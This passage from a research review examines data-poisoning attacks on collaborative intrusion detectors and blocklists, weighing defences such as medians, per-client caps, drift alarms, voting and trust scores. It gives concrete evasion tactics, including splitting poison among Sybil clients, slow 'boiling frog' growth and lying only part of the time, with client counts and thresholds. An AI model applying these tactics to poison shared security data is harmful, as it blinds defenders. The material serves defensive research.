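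1. It tests each client's model on its own labelled traffic and calculates an F1 score, a measure like the one in the oilfield experiments.
2. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve often used to model failures, to all the scores.
3. It calculates what share of that distribution lies below each client's score.
4. It averages the models of a fixed number of clients with the highest shares and leaves out the rest.

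Ranking the clients by F1 score would select the same ones as using the curve, because a higher score always has a larger share of the distribution below it. The server also keeps a fixed number of clients, so it rejects the rest even when nobody is attacking.

The scores themselves are useful. In one experiment, 20 clients held very different mixes of data from a public dataset with four types of traffic. Three of them altered 10% of their examples of one type to make the pooled model worse at recognising it.

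| Method | Share of the targeted traffic recognised | Overall F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging without an attack | 76.1% | 89.8% |
| Plain averaging under attack | 3.6% | 76.0% |
| WeiDetect under attack | 74.6% | 87.0% |

WeiDetect also worked against flipped labels, which can pass a norm bound. When the attackers flipped half the labels of one class in the same dataset, the pooled model still recognised 73% of that class with WeiDetect, but none of it with any of the five other defences. On a second dataset, the differences in overall score were smaller, and a rival method that groups and clips updates sometimes did better than WeiDetect.

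The method depends on having suitable labelled traffic. Sameera and colleagues built their held-out set from examples that a model already classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. Learning to recognise a difficult new attack adds little to an honest client's score on such easy examples, and the client might lose its place to one with ordinary data. The researchers deliberately exclude weak honest models along with poisoned ones. They measured the pooled model's performance, not how many honest clients the method rejected.

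They also assumed that attackers could change training data but not edit the model's weights. A backdoor that reacts only to an artificial marker could get a normal score, because the server's examples don't contain the marker.

### Poison that stays close to normal data

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied attackers who limit their own damage to avoid detection. They attacked regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and chooses false examples that maximise

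α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

after scaling the two terms to a similar size. Damage is the poisoned model's prediction error. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and at α = 0.1 stealth matters most. The formula for risk is lowest for an example that lies about one typical error above or below the line that fits the clean data. Such an example looks ordinary by itself, but many of them on the same side pull the line towards them.

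The stealthier attacks did less damage to an undefended model, but at α = 0.1, most defences that discard examples with unusually large errors made predictions under these attacks worse than having no defence. The false examples had moved the fitted line, so honest examples on the other side now had the largest errors, and the defences discarded them.

This result is more worrying for AUROR than for F-Secure's envelope. Like the failed defences, AUROR's definition of normal comes from the same batch that the attacker has poisoned. The envelope was learned from earlier reports, so poison in today's batch can't shift its boundary. In the regression experiments, a defence with a small set of trusted examples also did well on most of the datasets. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed BayesClean, which needs no trusted data. It estimates how uncertain each prediction is and discards examples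 too far outside that range. It was most useful when more than 20% to 30% of the examples were poisoned, a far larger share than an attacker with a few dozen clients among thousands would control.

An attacker can still stay inside a fixed boundary. How much the boundary restricts an attack depends on how many false launches fit into an acceptable report, which Marchal and colleagues didn't measure. Suppose the boundary allows a share of 0.01% in category 6, about eleven times the average. A client with 90,000 launches could then add nine false ones. Hiding Teams starting Outlook would take about 1,600 such clients, while hiding the pair that needs only 90 false launches would take ten.

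## What if the attacker uses several clients or moves slowly?

An attacker who needs N false launches and controls n clients can put N/n launches in each report. A cap of B launches per pair therefore forces the attacker to use at least N/B clients, but it does not stop an attacker who controls that many.

Marchal and colleagues split the inflation attack on their five target pairs in this way. Each controlled client reported the same pair, but with a smaller count. The table below is based on their attack with no defence in place. The last column assumes that the cap doesn't change the honest counts.

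| Target pair | False launches in total | Each of 5 clients | Each of 50 clients | Clients needed at a cap of 1,000 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe starts cabarc.exe | 2,796,680 | 559,336 | about 55,900 | 2,797 |
| KAPS.exe starts conhost.exe | 89,935 | 17,987 | about 1,800 | 90 |
| ngentask.exe starts WerFault.exe | 36,125 | 7,225 | about 720 | 37 |
| services.exe starts check_mk_agent.exe | 15,850 | 3,170 | 317 | 16 |
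| Teams.exe starts OUTLOOK.EXE | 14,495 | 2,899 | about 290 | 15 |

With five clients, all five pairs reached category 1, the least suspicious on this scale of 1 to 10. An attack from a single client had left KAPS.exe in category 2, but splitting the attack probably doesn't explain the difference. The divided attacks used about 4% more false launches in total, as they would with a safety margin of 25% instead of 20%.

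An attacker can also divide a flood of unrelated rare pairs among several clients. If 50 clients each took a different part of the larger flood in the attack study, each would add about 65 pairs and 6,900 launches. Dividing the list of pairs works better than dividing each pair's count, because a count of 15 is too small to give each of 50 clients a whole launch. Marchal and colleagues expected their results for divided inflation to apply to floods too, but did not test this.

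Splitting an attack among several clients helps the attacker less against a test of shares. The elliptic envelope still caught 249 of 250 reports when 50 clients split each attack. An aggregator might be able to do without such a test by combining the reports more cautiously.

### Medians and trimmed counts

Robust aggregation limits the effect of extreme values without deciding which reports are false. Marchal and colleagues tried two such rules in place of the ordinary sum:

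- **Median.** The aggregator uses the middle value of the clients' counts for a pair.
- **Trimmed mean.** The aggregator trims the largest positive counts for a pair, as in the earlier test with rescaling, but discards up to 50% of them instead of 10%. It doesn't discard small counts, because most clients already report zero for most pairs.

The study's formula takes the median over all clients, which would always give zero for a pair that only three of 3,149 clients have seen. The published results instead fit a calculation in which the aggregator takes the median among the clients that reported the pair and multiplies it by their number.

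For example, three honest clients reported the command prompt starting cabarc.exe, apparently 1, 8 and 15 times. One attacker added a fourth, enormous count. The two middle values were then 8 and 15, and the calculation seems to have used the lower one. Multiplying 8 by the four reporters gives 32, which matches the published count. The ordinary sum without the attack was 24, so the attacker raised the count by only 8.

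The table shows the category that each pair reached when the attackers aimed for category 1.

| Target pair | Honest clients that reported it | Median, with 1 / 5 / 10 attackers | 50% trimming, with 1 / 5 / 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe starts cabarc.exe | 3 | 5 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 1 / 1 |
| services.exe starts check_mk_agent.exe | 2 | 5 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 1 / 1 |
| KAPS.exe starts conhost.exe | 4 | 5 / 1 / 1 | 5 / 1 / 1 |
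| Teams.exe starts OUTLOOK.EXE | 5 | 5 / 5 / 1 | 4 / 4 / 1 |
| ngentask.exe starts WerFault.exe | 1 | 5 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 1 |

Both rules worked against one attacker. Five attackers defeated them on four of the five pairs, and ten attackers defeated them on all five.

Trimming less than half was weaker even against a single attacker. At 30%, ngentask.exe reached category 1 and services.exe reached category 2. These two pairs had only two or three reporters including the attacker, and 30% of three reports is less than one, so the aggregator discarded nothing.

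### How a few clients become a majority

A median is safe as long as most values are honest. Attackers would need at least 1,575 clients for a majority of the full pool of 3,149, but h + 1 are enough if the aggregator counts only the clients that reported a pair and h of those are honest.

This explains every result for the median in the table. The five pairs had one to five honest reporters each, so an attacker needed two to six clients. For Teams starting Outlook, there were five attackers and five honest clients, and Marchal and colleagues point out that the attack would have succeeded with a sixth attacker.

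Using the median helps the attackers once they are in the majority. For KAPS.exe, the published count implies that each of five attackers reported 3,038 launches, or 15,190 in total. The median of all nine reports was then also 3,038. The aggregator multiplied this by nine to get 27,342, in effect replacing the four honest counts with the attackers' number.

The median also reduced the number of false launches needed to hide the cabarc.exe pair, from about 2.8 million without a defence to a total of about 96,000 across five clients. This is probably because a median ignores the large counts from busy machines, so common programs look less common and the pair count expected by chance falls.

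The trimmed mean failed for a similar reason, and the attackers' identical counts made the failure worse. The published results suggest that the aggregator removed only counts above a cut-off. With five equal false counts and three honest ones, the cut-off equalled the false count, so the aggregator kept all five. Removing exactly four of the eight reports would have left one false count, which the attackers could have made larger.

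Taking the median over the whole fleet, including zeros, would require an attacker to control half of all clients. But any pair seen by fewer than half the machines would then get a count of zero. Most pairs in F-Secure's pool are far rarer than that, so the model would lose nearly all its information about rare launches. Some shared blocklists use a milder form of this idea, ignoring an address until several contributors have reported it.

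Other anomaly detectors would have the same difficulty, because this is the needle-in-a-haystack problem that Wagner warned about.

### Rare pairs that nobody else reports

When an attacker floods the system with unrelated rare pairs, the attacker is the only client reporting most of them. The median of one report is that report, so a single client determines the median for those pairs.

The experiments with one attacker confirmed this. The five target pairs started in category 6 or 7. With the ordinary sum, the flood moved four of them to category 4 and one to category 5. With the median, all five ended in category 4, so one pair looked less suspicious than it did without a defence. With 50% trimming, two pairs ended in category 5, one more than without a defence, and the other three ended in category 4.

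### What robust rules cost on an ordinary day

Marchal and colleagues also applied the rules to the 3,149 reports before adding any poison, and compared the resulting models with the original in the same way as for the envelope.

| Rule | Average change in category |
|---|---|
| Rescaling with 10% trimming | 0.75 |
| Median | 0.92 |
| 30% trimming | 0.96 |
| 50% trimming | 1.13 |

The average pair moved by about one category. Hundreds of pairs moved by two or more, and with the median and 50% trimming, some moved by five. A change of five could take a pair from category 6 to category 1, which is what a poisoner wants.

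These changes are large because clients differ widely. If nine laptops launch a pair once each and a build server launches it 991 times, the sum is 1,000, but the median multiplied by the ten reporters is 10. Using the median discards the build server's legitimate count as if it were an error.

The researchers counted any change to the model as a loss because F-Secure had tuned and tested the original. They did not measure how many real attacks each altered model would miss. Even so, an operator who switched to one of these rules would have to set up and test the detector again, and the protection would fail against an attacker using six clients.

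### Making clients expensive

If splitting an attack across several clients defeats a check, the operator can try to limit how many clients an attacker gets. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend strong client authentication. For example, each client could sign its reports with a secret key that comes with a paid licence, so that nobody could create a thousand Sybil clients on one computer for free.

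Authentication doesn't stop an attacker who breaks into genuine clients, because those machines hold valid keys. It only changes the cost of an attack, which matters most when authentication is combined with another check. If a licence costs $50, then under a cap of 1,000 launches per pair, hiding Teams' launch of Outlook takes 15 clients, or $750. Hiding the cabarc.exe pair takes 2,797 clients, or about $140,000. With the median alone, no target in the experiments would cost more than $300 to hide.

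Clients are also not always independent. An intruder who takes over the software that manages a customer's computers may gain control of hundreds of clients at once. The aggregator could apply its bounds to each customer as well as to each machine, although this would limit how much large honest customers can contribute.

Some systems can't identify their clients, for instance because contributors must stay anonymous. Researchers have proposed detecting Sybil clients by how similar their reports are. This might catch the five clients that each reported 3,038 launches of the same rare pair. But Kirichenko and colleagues consider these methods easy to evade because they rely on strong assumptions about how similar the fake clients are. The attacker could, for example, have each client report a different count.

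### Comparing a client with its own past

Honest clients differ from one another, but a single client's reports may still be similar from day to day. An aggregator can therefore compare each new report with earlier ones from the same client.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the client from the postgres.exe example, plotting the distribution of its scores before and after adding false launches. When they added 13,683 or 145,920, the poisoned report clearly contained more launches with very low scores. Both floods of unrelated pairs also stood out, but an attack that needed only hundreds of false launches remained hard to see.

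This evidence is encouraging but slight. The researchers judged one client's plots by eye, so there is no detection rate or false rejection rate. An honest client can also change abruptly, for example when its owner installs new software.

Splitting an attack across clients also undermines the comparison. If 50 clients shared the 13,683 launches, each would add about 274, which is within the range that was hard to detect. The method assumes that each client starts out honest, but an attacker who buys a new licence can include some false launches from the first day, so they become part of the client's normal history.

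Marchal and colleagues rejected history checks for F-Secure's model because storing every client's changing tables would demand too much of the aggregator. A smaller version might store only the 18 shares that the envelope uses. For 40,000 clients that would be 720,000 numbers a day, which is little data, but the study did not test whether such a summary would be enough.

### Alarms on the pooled model

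The aggregator can also watch the pooled model and raise an alarm if its category thresholds jump between rounds. Splitting an attack across clients doesn't evade this check, because the thresholds depend on the total number of false launches, not on who sent them.

The larger of F-Secure's two floods raised the density of very low scores 30-fold, which should set off such an alarm. The smaller flood only doubled that density, which Kirichenko and colleagues considered hard to distinguish from concept drift, the gradual change in what honest clients do.

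An attacker can avoid a sudden jump by increasing the flood in steps. If the alarm allows growth by a factor g in each round, reaching a factor F takes ln F / ln g rounds. A 30-fold increase takes five rounds if the flood doubles each round and 19 rounds if it grows by 20%, which is less than three weeks with daily rounds. In F-Secure's system, the attacker would have to send more false launches each time, because every report covers only a recent period and earlier false launches stop counting.

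Comparing the thresholds with those of a month ago would expose this growth, but would also set off more false alarms about legitimate changes. An alarm doesn't identify the clients responsible, but the operator can return to an older model while looking for them.

Inflating a single pair would probably not trigger the alarm at all. The 13,683 launches in the postgres.exe example were 0.06% of the pool and would hardly move the thresholds. To notice them, the aggregator would have to watch the counts of individual pairs, but a legitimate new program can also raise a count from zero to thousands in a day.

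Attackers can also target drift alarms. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study attacks on tools that warn when malware has changed so much that a classifier may no longer recognise it. They note that these tools differ from malware classifiers in both purpose and technique. Operators therefore can't assume that results about attacks on classifiers also apply to drift alarms.

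### Poisoning that grows every week

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) reports a well-known experiment on slow poisoning. It used traffic records from Abilene, an American research backbone network that carried data between cities, with 12 sites and 15 links. The attacker wants to send a flood of traffic from one site to another without setting off the network's anomaly detector.

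The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, and four such directions captured most of the variation in Abilene. The detector splits each measurement y into a part that these directions explain and a remainder:

y = y(normal) + y(remainder)

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing the anomalies it found.

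Before the attack, the attacker sends junk traffic, which the researchers call chaff, along the route the attack will take. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more. PCA treats the directions of largest variation as normal, so it starts to include this one, and the later flood leaves only a small remainder.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers with different knowledge of network traffic. The least informed added chaff at random times. A better informed attacker could see the current traffic on one link and added chaff only when that traffic was above average, adding more the higher it rose, which exaggerated the natural peaks. A third, unrealistic attacker knew all traffic on the network, including future traffic, and could add chaff anywhere.

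None of the attackers could delete honest traffic or falsify the network's measurements. The researchers ruled out this kind of falsification because false measurements would disagree with those of neighbouring sites and could expose the compromised router. Similar agreement between independent sources also made CrossCheck useful.

In the slow version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector accepts the small amount in the first week, which shifts the next week's model slightly, so that model accepts more. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, describes four schedules for increasing the chaff.

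| Weekly growth in chaff | Time for the chaff to double | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 weeks | Many more missed attacks within a few weeks |
| 5% | 14 weeks | Many more missed attacks within a few weeks |
| 2% | 35 weeks | The same effect after many weeks, with less risk of discovery |
| 1% | 70 weeks | The same effect after many weeks, with less risk of discovery |

At moderate amounts of chaff, the one-week attacks began to make the detector perform little better than random guessing. The slow attack could raise the share of missed floods just as high with far less chaff. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) applied the same idea to network coordinate systems, in which computers estimate the delays between one another.

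### A median that did help

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector, ANTIDOTE. It replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 100, the median absolute deviation stays at 1, while the variance becomes far larger. ANTIDOTE's alarm threshold also allows for more large remainders than a bell curve would predict.

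The new detector rejected more of the poisoned training data than the original and missed fewer attacks. Nelson found that with 10% chaff, the new detector's balance of missed attacks and false alarms was only slightly worse than without poisoning, while the original's was clearly worse. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well.

ANTIDOTE also protected routes more evenly. In the original detector, the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles were consistently easy to attack because they accounted for so much of the normal variation. ANTIDOTE removed that weakness, though one route at Washington was moderately exposed under both detectors.

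A median worked here but failed for F-Secure because the data differ. Every link in Abilene produces a measurement in every interval, so an attacker has to counteract a week of honest readings for each pattern. In F-Secure's data, a rare pair of programs may have only one honest report.

### How far patience can take an attacker

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how far an attacker can move a simple detector over time. The detector stores the centroid (average) of n past examples and flags any new example more than a distance r from it. It learns from each example it accepts. The attacker wants it to accept a particular attack that currently lies outside that distance.

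The best poison lies just inside the boundary, in the direction of the planned attack. Each accepted example drags the centroid that way and opens room for the next one. Let D be the distance that the centroid has moved, measured in multiples of r, and i the number of poisoned examples. If the attacker supplies all of the new data, the outcome depends on the detector's memory:

- If the detector remembers everything, D is at most ln(1 + i/n). Each poisoned example matters less than the one before, because the average includes more and more data.
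- If it always averages over n examples and gives up old data as new data arrive, D = i/n. Each poisoned example moves the centroid by the same amount.

For a detector that starts with 1,000 examples, the required effort is as follows.

| Distance to move (in multiples of r) | Poison needed with unlimited memory | Poison needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
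| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |

Unlimited memory forces an attacker to send many more poisoned reports to shift the detector far, but hardly affects small shifts. It also stops the detector from adapting to changes in honest data, which is the reason for retraining it.

The result is quite different if honest data keep arriving. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new data. On average, honest examples lie at the original centroid, so they pull the detector back by D. Poisoned examples pull it forward by at most 1. The two forces balance when ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, which gives

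D = ν / (1 − ν)

With a fixed window, the expected shift after i new examples, honest and poisoned together, is

D = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν / (1 − ν)

The term in square brackets approaches 1 but never exceeds it. If the attack lies beyond the limit, an attacker with a constant share of the data can continue for years and still fail, apart from small random fluctuations.

### Adding a ceiling on false alarms

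This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest example. But some honest examples fall outside the boundary as the centroid moves away from them. The detector then stops learning from those examples, so the attacker's share of the accepted data rises.

Kloft and Laskov therefore added a second safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest examples, the operator restores an earlier, safe version. The limit on the expected shift becomes

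D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

| Attacker's share of the data | Limit if the detector accepts all honest data | Limit with a false alarm ceiling of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 |

With a ceiling this low, the limit is almost as strict as in the simpler calculation. The proof assumes that honest data don't drift and are spread evenly on both sides of the centroid along the direction of the attack. It holds even if the attacker always knows the detector's exact state.

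If the ceiling is too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep switching the learning off, and an attacker might provoke false alarms to do the same. A ceiling that is too high can let the poisoning succeed before anyone notices. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, and only then letting the detector learn from it.

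### The limits in a test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on ten days of recorded requests to a web server at a German research institute. For the attacks, they used 20 known exploits, inputs that make vulnerable software run an intruder's code. The detector compared requests by the three-character sequences they contained.

An attacker who supplied all the new data needed to replace only 2% to 35% of the 250 training examples to get each exploit accepted. This worked even though the detector was designed to preserve variety by discarding the old example most similar to each new one.

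According to the formula, the exploits required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic when the attacker's share was limited. Kloft and Laskov simulated the easiest and hardest cases, using a detector with a fixed window.

| Exploit | Predicted minimum share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

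The predictions were accurate, but how hard it is for an attacker to produce 5.5% of the traffic depends on how busy the server is. A single machine might be enough on a quiet internal server, while a busy public website would require a great deal of traffic.

In a pool of 3,149 clients with equal weight, 5.5% is about 173 clients and 15.2% is about 479. Without equal weights or a cap, one client might be enough, since the busiest client in F-Secure's attack study sent a quarter of all launches. A bound on each report is therefore useful even though attackers can split their poison, because it ties their share of the data to the number of clients they control.

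The same formula shows why sparse features remain vulnerable. The limit ν/(1 − ν) is the number of poisoned examples for each honest one. That ratio may be 0.05 in a large pool of shared measurements, but it is 5 for a pair of programs with one honest reporter and five attackers. Kloft and Laskov's theorem doesn't apply directly to F-Secure's score, which is not an average, but the median failed because of the same imbalance.

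A later dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, makes similar estimates for three other common detectors: DBSCAN and the local outlier factor, which look for points in sparse regions, and the one-class support vector machine. It estimates the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to hide an attack from each detector, then checks the estimates against the number actually needed on standard test data. An operator could use such an estimate before deployment to judge whether a detector is robust enough to use.

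## Which checks protect shared attack statistics and blocklists?

Rare program pairs are hard to protect because so few honest clients report them. Shared lists of attackers are easier to protect because many honest clients can report a machine that scans the whole internet. DShield, for example, collects firewall logs and publishes the most active attack sources and the most frequently probed ports. AbuseIPDB takes complaints about individual IP addresses, and CrowdSec builds a blocklist from sightings by machines that run its software.

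Fung and Boutaba (2013), in *Design and Management of Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, point out that DShield and two similar networks focused on sharing information quickly enough to stop a fast-moving attack and did not address malicious insiders.

### Ranking by votes instead of totals

Suppose four honest clients and one attacker report counts of connection attempts on four ports (numbered entry points for network services). The honest clients recorded no attempts on port 8443.

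| | Port 22 | Port 445 | Port 3389 | Port 8443 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 400 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Client B | 300 | 350 | 50 | 0 |
| Client C | 500 | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| Client D | 200 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| **Total attempts** | 1,400 | 900 | 420 | 50,000 |
| **Clients reporting the port** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Points from ranked votes** | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A ranking by total attempts puts port 8443 far ahead, and analysts would waste time on an attack that isn't happening. The attacker could also fill the top of a published list with invented sources, so that readers miss a real one.

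*Securing Collaborative Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cheung, 2011) calls this statistic poisoning and proposes a two-part remedy. The first part, contributor-level aggregation, counts clients instead of individual records. In its simplest form, each client counts once per port, however many attempts it reports. One client then counts toward port 8443, and four count toward each of the three real ports. But the real ports are now tied, because the count ignores how much traffic each client saw.

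Preferential voting, the second part, recovers some of that information. Each client ranks the items it has seen, and the aggregator combines the rankings. The last row of the table uses the Borda count, one of the simplest ways to combine them, with three points for a client's first choice, two for the second and one for the third. Port 22 comes first with 11 points, and port 8443 comes last with 3.

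The attacker's 50,000 attempts now count no more than a single attempt would. Two attackers could raise port 8443 to 6 points, above port 3389, but it would take four to put it in first place. A single vote can still affect a close ranking. If the attacker voted for port 445 instead, that port would tie with port 22 at 11 points.

In Cheung's experiments, the combined method detected large-scale attacks effectively and resisted poisoning better than the basic calculation. It works best on large-scale attacks. If one hospital actually received 50,000 attempts on port 8443, its report would look the same as the attacker's, and the method would rank it low. An operator who wants to notice attacks on a single client needs a separate list for them. As with every rule that gives each client one vote, the protection also depends on how hard it is to create Sybil clients.

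### How many clients should have to agree?

A blocklist can ignore an address until a minimum number of clients have reported it. A higher minimum makes it harder to get an innocent address listed through false reports, but it also delays or prevents the listing of real attackers.

Suppose a blocklist has 1,000 clients and a scanner has an equal and independent chance of reaching each one in a day. The table shows how often enough clients would see it.

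| Clients required | Scanner that reaches 1% of clients on average | Scanner that reaches 0.1% on average | Clients an attacker must control to frame an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 63% | 1 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 8% | 3 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 10 | 54% | almost 0% | 10 |

Requiring three clients keeps almost all of the busier scanners but drops most of the quieter ones. An intruder who attacks only one victim will never reach that minimum, which is the same limitation as in the voting example.

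Fung and Boutaba warn that when clients vote by simple majority to exclude suspicious members, colluding clients can evade the vote or even exploit it. Once the colluders have a majority, they can exclude the honest clients.

The minimum is only meaningful if the reports are independent. In Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (2026), Ankit Kumar Honey of GitHub describes how easily they can lose that independence. Honey leads the team behind Dependabot, a tool that warns software developers about dangerous packages, and this year the team began importing reports of malicious packages from a public collection. An organisation that contributes to such a collection and also reads from it will eventually get its own reports back, with no sign of where they came from. If its system treats them as independent confirmation, it counts the same report twice. Honey recommends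 that the organisation keep a fingerprint of every report it submits and discard any incoming report that matches.

VirusTotal shows how many antivirus products consider a file or website malicious, but there is no agreed number at which a verdict becomes reliable. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that some customers of a large security company treated one to three detections as a sign that a domain was harmless. The researchers also suspect that other services pick up the company's detections, including its mistakes, in which case several products may agree because they copied the same error.

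### Lists of things that should not be blocked

Operators can prepare for reports that are often wrong or would do serious harm if wrong. MISP, an open-source platform on which organisations share signs of attack, does this with *warninglists*. According to *Warning Lists*, documentation from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, these include private network addresses, public infrastructure, common domains and the fingerprint of an empty file. All empty files have the same fingerprint, so a detector that used it would raise an alarm on every one of them.

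MISP can apply the lists at three points:

- **At intake.** A strict setting rejects a matching entry. A softer one saves it but switches off its use for detection. Neither is active unless the importer asks for it.
- **On display.** An analyst who looks at a matching entry sees a warning.
- **At export.** The system can leave matching entries out of the data it sends to firewalls and other detectors, while analysts can still read them.

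The softer setting and the export filter suit poisoned reports better than outright rejection, because well-known addresses do sometimes take part in attacks. CIRCL stresses that a match is a reason to review an entry, not proof that it is harmless. A missing match is also inconclusive, since the relevant list may be out of date or switched off.

The way a list compares values also matters. MISP supports exact matches, address ranges, domain names with their subdomains, text patterns and plain substrings. A substring rule for "example.org" would also match "example.org.attacker.net", which belongs to someone else. An attacker who knew about the rule could register such a name to stay off the blocklist. A domain rule avoids this because it matches only example.org and its subdomains.

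### How many mistakes do such lists prevent?

Liu and colleagues measured the mistakes that remain when their company checks domains against rankings of popular websites, known internet services and a set of domains that its staff trust before blocking them. The company's detectors flag about 1.6 million new domains a day as malicious, and more than 65,000 organisations use the results in their firewalls. Despite the checks, customers reported 123,491 suspected mistakes between 2019 and 2024, and the company accepted 98% of these reports.

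Longer lists would not have solved the problem. Even a list combining several public rankings of popular sites covered only about 38% of the domains in the complaints. About half of the domains in the complaints ranked below the top five million in one ranking based on browser traffic. A list long enough to include them would also let through many malicious sites, because rankings of only a million sites already contain some.

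These figures cover mistakes that got past the company's lists, so they understate how many mistakes the lists prevent. Many of the accepted complaints concerned small-business websites that intruders had taken over and the owners had since cleaned up. The detector was right to flag these sites at the time, but they stayed blocked after the cleanup. None of these cases was known to result from poisoning.

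A list of popular names will stop an attacker from getting Google blocked, but there is a good chance that a small clinic or a volunteer's server isn't on any list and so is left unprotected.

Liu and colleagues built IOBHunter, which uses a language model to search the web for evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate. Anyone can publish false evidence for a malicious site, so the system accepts a page only if a chain of trustworthy sources connects it to a government organisation. In a two-month trial on 15 million flagged domains, it found evidence for 6,571. Of these, 4,338 had been flagged by mistake and 2,051 were legitimate sites that intruders had compromised. In the other 182 cases (2.8%), the evidence was wrong, mainly because the language model had hallucinated it.

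### Trust scores based on test questions

A system can give more weight to clients whose past reports were accurate. In some collaborative networks without a central aggregator, detectors query one another about the severity of alarms. To test a peer's reliability, a detector occasionally sends it an alarm of known severity, disguised as an ordinary request.

Meng, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Evaluation of Advanced Collusion Attacks on Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, describe a scheme in which each answer k gets a score Fₖ between 0 and 1. For a detector that has answered enough tests and never replies "don't know", the trust score is

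T = Σ Fₖ λ^tₖ / Σ λ^tₖ

where tₖ is the age of the answer and λ = 0.9, so older answers count for less. A newcomer starts at 0.5 and has to reach 0.8 before others use its answers. In their simulation of 20 detectors, the scores took about 20 days to settle.

"Don't know" replies pull the score only slightly towards 0.5. By the study's full formula, a detector that replies "don't know" to half of the tests and averages 0.95 on the rest still scores 0.87. It could therefore reply "don't know" to many real attacks without losing its influence.

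Earlier tests of such schemes assumed that a malicious detector always sends false information. Meng and colleagues first repeated that test with three of the most expert detectors, whose trust scores soon fell below the threshold of 0.8. They then tried a *random poisoning attack*, in which the same three sent false information half the time. Two lost some trust but never fell below the threshold, and the third fell below it for a few days and then recovered. In a real network of 25 detectors, none of the three malicious detectors fell below the threshold.

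The researchers attribute this partly to the number of ordinary requests. With 10 tests among 100 messages, each lie has only a 10% chance of being an answer to a test. That delays discovery, but it can't be the whole explanation. The attacker doesn't know which messages are tests, so about half of the answers to tests are lies too, and the average should eventually reflect that.

How far a detector's average falls depends on the score each lie receives. If a truthful answer scores 1 and a lie scores s, a detector that lies half the time averages (1 + s)/2. For that average to stay at 0.8, s has to be at least 0.6. The scheme apparently scored lies that high, perhaps because it gives partial credit for a wrong severity.

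Stricter scoring would catch this attacker, but not one who lies less often. Even if every lie scored zero, an attacker could lie one time in five and still average 0.8. Raising the threshold would force the attacker to lie less, but it would also exclude honest detectors that are less skilled, since their scores settle lower. An attacker could do better by telling the truth about everything except one planned attack. Only a test that happened to resemble that attack would expose the lie.

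Meng and colleagues measured trust scores but not the harm from false reports, so it is unclear how much harm a detector does if it sends false reports half the time. They suggest sending more tests, which would add traffic, and combining the trust scores with other evidence about each detector.

### Poisoned advice that the receiver learns from

False reports do more lasting harm if the receiver trains on them. *Ataques de Envenenamento de Rótulos contra a Detecção de Zero-Day*, a 2026 study of label poisoning by Siervo, Chessio and colleagues, examines detectors that query each other when their own classifiers disagree, when none of those classifiers has a good record on similar traffic, or when the traffic is unlike any they have processed before. The detector that sent the query then adds the answer to its training data, so one false answer can influence many later decisions.

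The experiment used recorded communications between drones and their control stations. One detector could recognize only normal traffic and one type of attack. It was tested on 500 normal examples and 500 examples of two attacks that only its two advisers could recognize.

| Advice | Overall accuracy | Unknown attacks identified correctly (of 500) | Normal examples identified correctly (of 500) |
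|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0 | 468 |
| Honest | 97.7% | 499 | 478 |
| False half the time | 58.3% | 218 | 365 |
| Always false | 13.7% | 0 | 137 |

Advice that was false half the time still gave better overall accuracy than no advice, because the detector missed nearly all the new attacks on its own. But this advice also caused many more false alarms, with 116 normal examples labelled as attacks. When all the advice was false, the detector labelled every attack as normal and most of the normal traffic as attacks.

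The study describes one compromised adviser in its set-up but says in its results section that both were compromised. The complete failure in the last row fits two better, since an honest adviser would have identified at least some of the attacks. If so, the row shows a worst case in which comparing the advisers' answers would not have helped, because neither was honest.

Siervo and colleagues suggest three defences for future work: trust scores, asking several advisers before accepting a label, and a quarantine that keeps advised examples out of the training data until more evidence arrives. Trust scores alone may not work well, since an adviser that lied half the time defeated them in the study by Meng and colleagues. A quarantine has the advantage of not requiring the detector to identify who is lying.

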